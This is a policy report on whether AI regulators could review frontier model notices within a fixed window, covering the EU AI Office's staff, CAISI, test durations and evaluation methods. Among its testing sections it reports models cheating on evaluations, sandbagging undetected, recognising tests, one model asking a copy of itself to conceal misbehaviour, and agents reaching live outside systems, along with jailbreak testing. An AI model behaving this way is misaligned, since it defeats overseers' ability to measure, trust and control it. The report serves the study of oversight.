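# Whether AI regulators could review frontier model notices within a fixed window

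## What a fixed review window asks of a regulator

Under a notify-and-wait regime, a firm must tell a regulator what it plans to do and may go ahead only if a set time passes without objection. Governments already use such rules for large mergers, new chemicals and drug trials. For artificial intelligence, the rule would apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A developer would file a notice before release, and the regulator would then have a review window, usually 30 to 90 calendar days, in which to object. The question is whether the reviewing bodies could finish in that time.

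With the staff they had in late 2026, AI regulators could probably do only part of the work of reviewing frontier model notices within a fixed window. The European Commission's AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could read a developer's documents within a month, and could test a single model in some depth if they had access to it from the first day. Neither could do this for every frontier model if several notices arrived together. State agencies in California and New York would have to borrow most of the expertise. A longer window would help when notices arrive together but would not make up for an ongoing shortage of reviewers.

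### From the notice to the decision

The developer first files a notice that identifies the model, gives a planned release date and sets out its own evidence on what the model can do and how it has limited the risks. An official then checks that the notice is complete. Regimes of this kind commonly start the review window only once it is, because otherwise a developer in a hurry could file an incomplete notice and let the days run down while the regulator asked for the rest. Starting the window later can add an unofficial wait before the formal review begins.

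If reviewers examining a model or its paperwork find a gap, such as a missing test result, many regimes allow a clock stop, which pauses the review window while the regulator waits for the information. This protects the regulator from a slow or evasive developer, but it also lets an overloaded regulator gain time by asking questions. Because the pauses don't count toward the deadline, a review that officially meets its 90-day limit can take half a year.

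The regulator has until the window ends to decide whether to object. An objection might block the release, attach conditions to it or open a longer investigation. The law has to settle in advance whether a firm that has received no decision by the deadline may proceed, as in US merger review, or must keep waiting, as in US review of new chemicals.

### Why the default matters for capacity

Suppose a regulator can complete two reviews a month and receives three notices a month. If firms may proceed when the regulator has not responded by the deadline, one model in three goes to market without review. If firms must wait for a decision, no model is released unreviewed, but the backlog grows by one notice a month. After a year twelve notices are waiting, and a developer who files that day waits six months for a decision. The same shortage of review capacity exposes the public to unexamined risk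 under the first rule and delays developers under the second.

Lengthening the window from 30 days to 90 does little to help a regulator that receives three notices a month and can complete only two reviews, because its backlog keeps growing. The extra time is useful when a regulator has enough staff for an average month but too few for a busy one, such as when rival developers release models within days of each other.

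The default also affects the regulator's workload. If silence counts as consent, the regulator can skim a low-risk notice, put it aside and spend the time on a worrying one. If the firm must wait for an answer, the regulator has to decide on and sign off every notice, even the low-risk ones. Requiring an answer therefore looks safer but takes more staff for the same number of models.

A staff shortage also draws less political attention when models pass unread than when they wait in a queue. Developers stuck in a queue complain, and legislators hear about the regulator's budget or its supposed obstruction. Nobody complains when a model passes unread, so the shortage can last for years before an accident exposes it.

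### What the law requires now, and of whom

No AI law now in force in the European Union or the United States makes a developer wait for a regulator before releasing a model. China may be an exception, since its rules for public generative AI services combine a security assessment with a filing to the authorities. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to keep technical documentation and to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", or once the developer knows that it will. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027, takes a similar approach. The US federal government has only voluntary early access, for up to 30 days, under an executive order of 2 June 2026. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing,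 preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. The White House settled the testing framework under that order in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so an outsider cannot tell what a complete submission would contain.

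The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In California the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, and in New York a new office inside the Department of Financial Services will oversee the RAISE Act. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models but has no regulatory powers. According to a news list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), NIST's testers have worked jointly with UK AISI, including on a model not yet released.

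Those testers are CAISI, a unit of NIST within the Commerce Department that has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation; the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complains that national security had too long been used to justify "censorship and regulations". The unit took its third name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), at the end of September 2026. President Trump signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and NIST's staff page *Careers at CAISSI*, updated the next day, uses the new name. In late October FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI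 partnership* (2026) still described the unit as recently renamed, and some NIST notices still use the short form CAISI.

Although the center's name has changed, the 2025 statement and the current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, list nearly the same tasks. CAISI is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". None of these tasks gives it the power to object to a release, so it would need a new statute as well as more staff to run a notify-and-wait regime.

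Since 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one, as Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. It has not had to use those powers to a timetable. Christoph's account of its first months is largely about the Office's choices over whether to send every developer a routine request or wait for a failure, and how much harder to press firms that have not signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. The closest precedent Christoph finds is the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, and none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year. That may be a reasonable pace when the regulator chooses its cases,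 but under a notify-and-wait rule developers would decide which models came up for review and when, and four consecutive 90-day windows would pass in a year.

### Reading the file and running the model

The amount of work a regulator must fit into the window depends on what counts as a review. In a paper review, officials check the developer's own documents and test results without running the model. They can assess whether the developer tested for the right dangers, whether its conclusions follow from its results, and whether the safeguards match the risks it found. A small team can do this quickly, but it has to rely on tests that someone else designed and ran. If the developer's testers gave up too early, the team may not be able to tell from the documents.

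In hands-on testing, the regulator or its contractor runs its own tests on the model. Most of the labour goes into elicitation, which means using tools, prompts and repeated attempts to draw out the model's full ability. A model that fails a hacking task on the first try may succeed with better software tools or on the twentieth attempt, so a tester who stops early may wrongly report that the model is harmless.

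The EU's rules put document review before hands-on testing. The AI Office may evaluate a model if the documents prove insufficient or if its Scientific Panel of independent experts raises an alert, and Christoph notes that the Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. This order is a sensible way to save effort when there is no deadline. In a 30-day window, however, it would leave a regulator little time for testing, so the regulator would have to start reading, talking and testing at once, or decide within days which models to test.

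How much a regulator can do within a fixed window depends heavily on what it built beforehand. Some hands-on tests are quick to run once they exist, but building them can take much longer. The company Scale AI worked with CAISI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that measures how far a model helps with work that could serve good or harmful ends. Scale has already run about 30 frontier models through it. FedScoop dates the partnership to February 2025 and DualChem, its first benchmark, to October 2026, some twenty months later. A regulator cannot do that kind of work after a notice arrives. It also cannot simply borrow public tests, because models learn from tests that circulate widely. Scale's head of policy gave FedScoop this reason for governments to have their own tests.

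### People, money, access and authority

To review a notice within a fixed window, a regulator needs people who can test models, money, computing power, access to the model, and someone with authority to decide in time. A shortage of any one of these can make the regulator miss the deadline, and each shortage has a different remedy, so hiring more staff won't always help.

Reviewers need expertise in several fields, because a specialist in software exploits cannot judge the quality of a model's advice on growing a virus. CAISI's careers page lists software engineers, research scientists, experts in cyber and biological security, and measurement scientists, spread over six teams that NIST calls small. As of 30 September 2026, none of the teams was hiring. The staff also have seventeen assignments from the administration's AI Action Plan, including voluntary standards and analysis of foreign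 competition, so CAISI has fewer reviewers than employees.

A regulator can use money to make up for a shortage of staff only if there are qualified people to hire. Money pays for contractors and for the computing power used in elicitation, when testers run a model for hours on a single task and repeat the task many times. In Europe there may be too few people to hire. Christoph judges the pool of independent evaluators who could assess a frontier model to be even smaller than the AI Office's own staff. For the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have technical staff, secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department. According to the proposal, an outside assessor adds time as well as cost. In either case, the contract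 has to be in place before the notice arrives, because few governments can complete a procurement in 30 days.

Testers need more than the public product, because its safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do without them. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST (2026), and their agreements with CAISI allow for testing in classified settings. CAISI needs the developers' consent for all of this. The AI Office can compel access, including to source code, and under Article 101 of the AI Act a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But a fine would come long after the review window had closed. A week of argument over the terms of access would use up nearly a quarter of a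 30-day window, unless the rule started the window only when the testers had a working model.

Authority is the easiest of the four to overlook. Somebody has to turn testers' findings into an objection that will survive a challenge in court. UK AISI can test a model but has no power to stop it. In the United States, the 2026 order has the director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence service, set the standard and make the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists criticizes this because nobody outside the agency can catch an error. The arrangement has an advantage in speed, since one official can decide without waiting for another agency, but that official decides only whether a model falls under the voluntary scheme.

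Vacancies can also delay a review. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after three months in office, and NIST's director became acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). A statutory review window would have kept running during the handover. Even with the post filled, the decision itself takes time, because officials must draft the objection, lawyers must check it, and the developer will usually have a right to reply. If those steps take ten days, a 30-day window leaves 20 days for testing.

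## How long it takes to test one frontier model

Twenty days is close to what CAISI needed to test GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. The Chinese developer Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later. Excluding weekends and two federal holidays, the work took 14 working days. CAISI could start easily because Z.ai had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so there was no need to negotiate access. CAISI also skipped two difficult subjects: how far the model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, and loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down.

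A review of a closed model in every risk area would need more than that. If specialists, tests and access are all ready on the first day, 30 days is roughly enough to measure what one model can do in areas testers already know well. It is too short to build new tests or repeat much of the work when something goes wrong.

### From first access to final report

A tester first needs access to the model. For the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought (the text it writes while working through a problem) and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tools. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability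 Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers and testers follow common standards so that they spend less time negotiating such terms.

Before a cyber test, someone also has to make sure the model can attack only the practice targets. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the live systems of outside organizations. A misunderstanding with Irregular, a security firm that worked on the tests, had left test machines connected to the internet. The earliest incident dated from April 2026, but Anthropic did the review only after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in late July. A regulator that rushes this step could let a model attack real systems during the test.

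The testers then connect the model to a harness, the software that lets it run commands, use tools and keep working through a long task. CAISI loaded GLM-5.2 onto its own cloud servers, used the settings Z.ai recommended and reran two public benchmarks to see whether the model matched the scores Z.ai had reported. This check takes time, but it catches wrong settings that would otherwise make the model look weak. Developers make such mistakes with their own models. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and had to revise the model's scores on a health benchmark 19 days later because it had misconfigured the test.

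Elicitation has to come before the scored runs, since it determines which prompts and tools they use. IFP, a Washington think tank, says this takes experimentation because performance increasingly depends on the harness. Small choices can affect scores. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 on mathematics were 5 to 10 percent lower when it left out a prompt that Z.ai had written for the purpose.

After that, specialists in different dangers can test the model at the same time. Nine outside organizations tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that rates AI companies on safety. SecureBio covered biology, partly by hand, and Pattern Labs simulated attacks on networks. CAISI and UK AISI each tested cyber, biological and chemical abilities.

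Cyber tests are the easiest of these to standardize. In ExploitBench, one of the cyber tests CAISI ran on GLM-5.2, the model gets a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 such flaws, and software can score the results. For biology, CAISI recorded how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were right. That would take people who know the laboratory work.

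Tests for loss of control are harder to finish, because testers need tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR looks at whether a model could automate AI research, sabotage its developer's work or copy itself and keep running without permission. For a risk report early in the year, METR (2026) drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It also found that current AI agents can rebuild complex programs that would take a person weeks, so tasks that take a person an afternoon no longer show the limits of what these agents can do.

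A separate team can attack the safeguards while this goes on, since it works on a different version of the model. CAISI measured the abilities of American models with some safeguards switched off, then tested the safeguards on the version the public gets. For GLM-5.2, it tried 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) and used an automated system to invent attacks that might hijack the model while it handled someone's email. Testers can find a successful attack quickly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert effort. Testers who find nothing in six hours learn much less about the safeguards.

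Evaluators can start reading the transcripts while the tests are running, but they can't finish until the tests do. IFP describes evaluators combing through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it guessed its way to an answer, or failed because the question was faulty. AI can do some of the reading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used it on GPT-5 and caught many cases of cheating. If the readers find a fault in a test, the testers have to fix the test and run it again, which can take longer than the time left in the window if the fault is found in the last week.

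The last step in testing a model is reporting the results. CAISI (2026) published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, nine days after completing it. According to METR's Lucas Sato, METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025. OpenAI released the model six days later.

### How long testers have had

Outside testers of closed models have had from three days to more than five weeks of access. The Future of Life Institute reports the longest periods, having asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester. The software company MindStudio reports the shortest, three days for Apollo Research, a British evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, according to a copy of its report, Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*.

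| Model | Tester | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | One week before release | METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks before release | Longterm Wiki |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week before release | Charnock and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Unnamed | Three to five weeks at most | Future of Life Institute |
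| Grok 4 (2025) | Unnamed | More than five weeks at most | Future of Life Institute |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | CAISI | Up to 24 days after release | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | 22 days after release | CAISI |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | Three days | MindStudio |

The figures for closed models mostly reflect how long developers let testers work before a planned release. CAISI's tests of the two Chinese models are better evidence of how long the work takes, because no release date cut them short. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that no outside tester had had continuous access for more than three weeks, but METR's access to GPT-5 began four weeks before release. METR's access may have been interrupted.

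Tests have not become longer as models have become more capable. In late 2024, the American and British institutes also had limited time when they jointly tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Two years later, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cyber danger rating on its own scale, and Apollo Research had three days to test it.

Testers rarely publish how many people worked on an evaluation, so outsiders can't convert the elapsed days in the public record into person-days (one person's work for one working day). Ten people working for a week and two people working for five weeks put in the same number of person-days, but only the team of ten could work on several dangers at once. Even the elapsed time is hard to find for CAISI's evaluations of American models. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according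 to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, though the report on GLM-5.2 still appeared in July.

### Twenty working days in the EU code

The EU's voluntary code of practice gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of adequate testing time for most risks and methods, according to the copy of the final text published by Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*. Testers should have long enough to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The same standard covers the developer's own testers and the independent evaluators it brings in. Because the 20 days are only an example, a developer could argue for less, although Charnock and colleagues treat them as a requirement.

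A window of 30 calendar days contains about 21 working days. Testing to the EU standard takes 20, which would leave one working day for everything else, including access, the written objection and the developer's reply. If the decision takes ten calendar days, testers have about 14 working days left. CAISI spent that long on GLM-5.2 without testing for weapons or loss of control. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had at most a quarter of the EU's 20 days. A 60-day window contains about 43 working days, enough for the full 20 days of testing, a round of repeat tests and a decision.

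The code's 20-day figure is based on evaluators having the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to run tests in parallel and repeat them, and engineers who can find bugs that make the model look less capable than it is. A regulator without these would need longer to do the same work.

### How a short test misleads

Rushed testers tend to underestimate what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues find that with one to three weeks, evaluators can often identify only obvious weaknesses. They use basic prompts and public benchmarks because they have no time to build tools suited to the model or to repeat a test that failed. Even experienced testers can underestimate a model. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and CAISI thinks the likely reasons are its prompts, harness and limits on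 the model's output. The gap does little harm on a test of ordinary programming, but a similar gap on a test of cyberattacks could lead a regulator to clear a model it should have stopped.

The harness alone can change a result a great deal. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that GPT-6 Astra's headline score on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 at launch depended on the harness OpenAI had used. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the harness and the run. A tester with time for only one run in one harness cannot tell how much of a score comes from the model.

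When a model cheats, its test result can be too high or too low to be meaningful. METR's main measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its own tasks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

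More time would have helped with some of this. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so testers with a few more weeks could reword the tasks, close the loopholes and run them again. Testers without time to read the transcripts might not notice the cheating, and would report whatever score the software produced.

A longer window helps less with models that recognize a test. Apollo Research found little deception in a short evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but warned that the model might have behaved well because it could tell it was being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without its monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that the model breaks safety restrictions less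 often than its predecessor. These points offer some reassurance about the model's usual behavior, but they don't help a regulator decide whether a low score is real.

METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about the test environment, and worries that later models may simply learn to hide misbehaviour better. METR argues that to rule this out, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which conventional pre-release tests do not provide. Extending the window from 30 to 90 days would not change this if testers still had access to the model only through an outside connection.

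A longer test also leaves more time for the model to change before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly during 20 business days, so that the developer releases something the testers never saw. METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier version. After UK AISI found a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. UK AISI could not properly check that configuration. OpenAI may well have fixed the fault, and a rule that discouraged such repairs would be bad. But each repair calls for another test, and repairs tend to come when the window is nearly over.

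### Ready-made tests and early versions

Ready-made tests such as the chemistry set DualChem shorten the work, and several testers have them. UK AISI already had 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty when GPT-5.5 arrived, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.2 with three sets of tasks, ranging from single technical problems to open-ended searches for flaws in real software, according to its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. CAISI's assessment of the same model also relied mainly on existing benchmarks, its own and others', which largely explains how it finished in 14 working days.

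IFP seems optimistic in expecting a good set of tests to last many years before it needs major updates. On one of the mathematics tests CAISI used for GLM-5.2, all five models in its comparison scored above 97 percent, so the test is no longer useful for comparing them. OpenAI has dropped two of its older security tests for the same reason. Regulators can save weeks with ready-made tests, but they will need people building replacements even in months when no notice arrives.

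Early versions also help, because testers can set up their tools and run the first round while the model is still changing, then confirm the main results on the final one. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early versions of GPT-5 and the models it was considering for launch. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and outside testers sent Anthropic their first findings so that it could try to reproduce them on the final model. Testing early versions works reasonably well for measuring abilities, which seldom change much in the last few weeks, but badly for safeguards, which developers are still adjusting in the last days. It also leaves the final check to the developer unless testers get the finished model too.

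Some models need less testing. METR used a shorter assessment for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It checked whether the model fitted the trend of earlier ones, extended the trend forward and compared the result with the level of ability it considered dangerous. METR put the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend, and judged the model a low-risk step. The EU code similarly lets a developer skip outside evaluators for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed. A regulator could save a great deal of work this way on minor updates, but without testing, it could mistake an unusual model for a minor update.

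### What a paper review can find

A small team could read a developer's safety report in a few days, but how much it learned would depend on how much the developer disclosed. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of disclosure, from bare assurances that the developer ran certain tests, to reports that add the methods, sample sizes and margins of error, to complete internal evaluations with transcripts of attacks on the model. From a fuller report, a reviewer can tell without running any tests whether the developer's tests were large enough to be informative and whether they used a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues warn that some developers publish only results with the safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak.

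Documents also cover things that outside testers are unlikely to see. OpenAI told METR about incidents from its internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. For GPT-5, METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. When the cheating spoiled METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research. A regulator that put all its staff on hands-on testing would miss this evidence.

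A developer's account of its model can differ widely from what testers find, as it did for GLM-5.2. Z.ai described the model's programming ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, whose questions could not have leaked into the training data. Z.ai reported no results on cyberattacks, hijacking or safeguards. A reviewer with only the documents could have noticed that these tests were missing and asked for them. But testers had to run the model to discover that it never refused when given ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software.

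## The EU AI Office: staff, budget and expertise

At the end of July 2026 the EU's AI Office employed 145 people, but only 38 worked in its AI safety unit, which oversees the most capable models. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, so roughly 20 to 38 people could test a frontier model or judge a developer's own tests. Another 34, in the regulation and compliance unit, could help turn the findings into a decision that would withstand a legal challenge. Both units already have other work because they enforce the AI Act.

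### Counting the reviewers

About half of the Office's staff do work other than supervising AI developers. The European Commission's organisation chart for the Office includes units for robotics, innovation policy, and health and life science, which mainly promote AI.

The figures published in 2026 differ by a few people. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports a set that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave around June in reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament (MEP). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* each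 report another figure, which Commission officials supplied at the end of July.

| Date in 2026 | Whole Office | AI safety unit | Regulation and compliance unit | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About June | More than 140 | Over 40 | Not given | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July | Not given | 36 | Not given | Stan |
| 30 July | 145 | 38 | 34 | Soares |
| About 31 July | Not given | 71 with the regulation unit | 71 with the safety unit | Politis |

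The last two rows almost certainly describe the same people, give or take one. The safety unit may have lost a few staff between June and July, or Virkkunen may have counted people the officials left out, such as trainees. The best figure to use is 38, because it comes from the Commission and has a date and a breakdown by unit. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. That is close to the size of either unit alone.

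The Office has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In early 2024 the Commission expected to need about 100 people, with 20 transferred from other departments and 80 recruited from elsewhere, according to Euronews (2024). By that May it was promising more than 140, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, the German MEP Axel Voss (2024) wrote that the Office had about 85 staff at the end of 2024, and that only about 30 of them worked on the AI Act. In September 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff and hoped to add 35 by December, for a total of 160. Seven months after that date, it was still 15 short of that total.

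The Commission has proposed 38 extra posts for enforcement, but Soares reports that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Fortune (2026) prematurely described the Office as already expanding by 38 people. Politis gives the number as about 40, spread over both units and becoming available during 2027. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will grow from 72 people to about 110.

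### What the safety unit knows

Virkkunen told Parliament that the technical staff in the safety unit are particularly strong in cybersecurity. That equips the Office well for cyber tests, but it is little evidence of its ability to test for biological weapons or loss of control.

Some early recruits would be an asset to any testing team. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published around September 2025, names three: Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND who was the unit's first member; Simon Möller, who came from Google; and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from UK AISI. The Commission also recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the Office in two hiring rounds in 2024. But a team of this size relies heavily on a few individuals, and at least two people left the Office for UK AISI in 2025.

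The Office can also ask for help inside the EU's institutions. Virkkunen's reply mentioned a cybersecurity unit in the same Commission department and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. This help is again in cybersecurity, where the Office needs it least. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities prompted the parliamentary question.

### Money and outside evaluators

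Transformer puts the Office's budget at 46.5 million euros, using figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. This budget covers well over 100 responsibilities, so only part of it can go to testing models. UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, began with £100 million, more than twice as much.

The Commission told national governments in early 2024 that the EU's budget plan for 2021 to 2027 contained no additional money for the Office, according to Euronews. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the Commission would redistribute existing funds and whether the Office would have enough staff. The next long-term budget starts in 2028, so until then any large increase in the Office's funding would probably have to come from another programme.

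Outside evaluators could make up for some of the missing staff. The Commission has drafted rules for evaluating models and appointing independent experts, and the law firm CMS expects the rules to shape investigations in practice. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* describes three ways to appoint an expert. The Commission would normally use an open selection procedure, but it may also appoint members of its scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary rules for service contracts and grants.

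Only the direct appointment of panel members looks quick enough to start within a 30-day window. An open selection has to give candidates time to apply and officials time to compare them. A service contract would be just as slow if the Commission began the tender after a notice arrived, but signing one in advance with an evaluator who agrees to be available at short notice would avoid the delay. Quick access to outside experts matters most for biology and loss of control, where the Office's own staff seem thinnest.

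The scientific panel, whose alerts can trigger a model evaluation, has 60 independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. By November it had a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Its members are advisers rather than employees and also advise national authorities, so the Office might get five of them for a month but could not plan on having all 60.

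### Why hiring has been slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Transformer found recent job advertisements offering the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed very lightly. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said these would be good salaries in almost any other field but cannot compete in AI, where technical staff at leading companies can earn millions. The EU's fixed pay scales leave the Office little room to offer more to an exceptional candidate. The British government, facing the same market, let UK AISI pay more than the civil service normally does.

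Recruitment also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer. This delay seems at least as important as pay, because someone willing to take a large pay cut for public service may still be unwilling to wait half a year for an answer.

Commission staff must also be citizens of an EU country, which rules out most of the people who have worked at American and British laboratories. Political pressure to balance the 27 nationalities has slowed hiring too, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any written rule requires this balance. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said the pool of AI specialists with European nationality is very small, and those in demand tend to move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. A bigger budget would not change these constraints,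 but a nationality waiver for technical posts might.

The posts planned for 2027 are contract posts, and the EU's staff rules normally limit contracts of this kind in Commission departments to six years. Six years may be long enough for a young researcher, but the limit gives a senior specialist with a secure job less reason to move to Brussels. It also means the Office will regularly lose people who have learned to test models.

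Senior posts stayed empty longest. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced around the start of enforcement in August 2026 that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The job includes supporting model testing, so the Office spent most of its preparation time without its chief adviser on the subject. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* had argued that the Commission was unlikely to find the right person among existing EU staff, and that a suitable candidate could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at an AI company. The safety unit had no permanent head in September 2025, and the Commission's August 2026 announcement did not name one.

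### How the powers use staff time

The Office mostly deals with developers without using its formal powers. Since August 2025 it has held "technical compliance dialogues", in which staff and a developer discuss how the developer assesses and reduces risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, these remain the Office's "first tool of choice", and the Office expects to hold more of them now that it can enforce the rules. The dialogues take up the time of the same specialists who would review notices, but they also save time later, because staff who have discussed a developer's tests for a year will read its next safety report much faster.

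When dialogue with a company is not enough, the Office can send a formal request for information. Writing the request takes a few days, but reviewing the answers takes far longer because staff must read them, compare them with what the company has published and draft further questions. If each answer took three person-days, 30 answers would occupy four people for about a month.

Evaluating a model would take much more staff time. Ten people testing one model for the 20 business days suggested in the EU's code of practice would take 200 person-days, over twice the time needed to read those 30 answers, not counting the time to write a decision. The Office also has to establish that it may evaluate the model, agree the technical form of access and appoint any outside experts it uses. PPC Land notes that under the draft rules the Commission can use its investigative powers before opening formal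 proceedings, which removes one possible delay.

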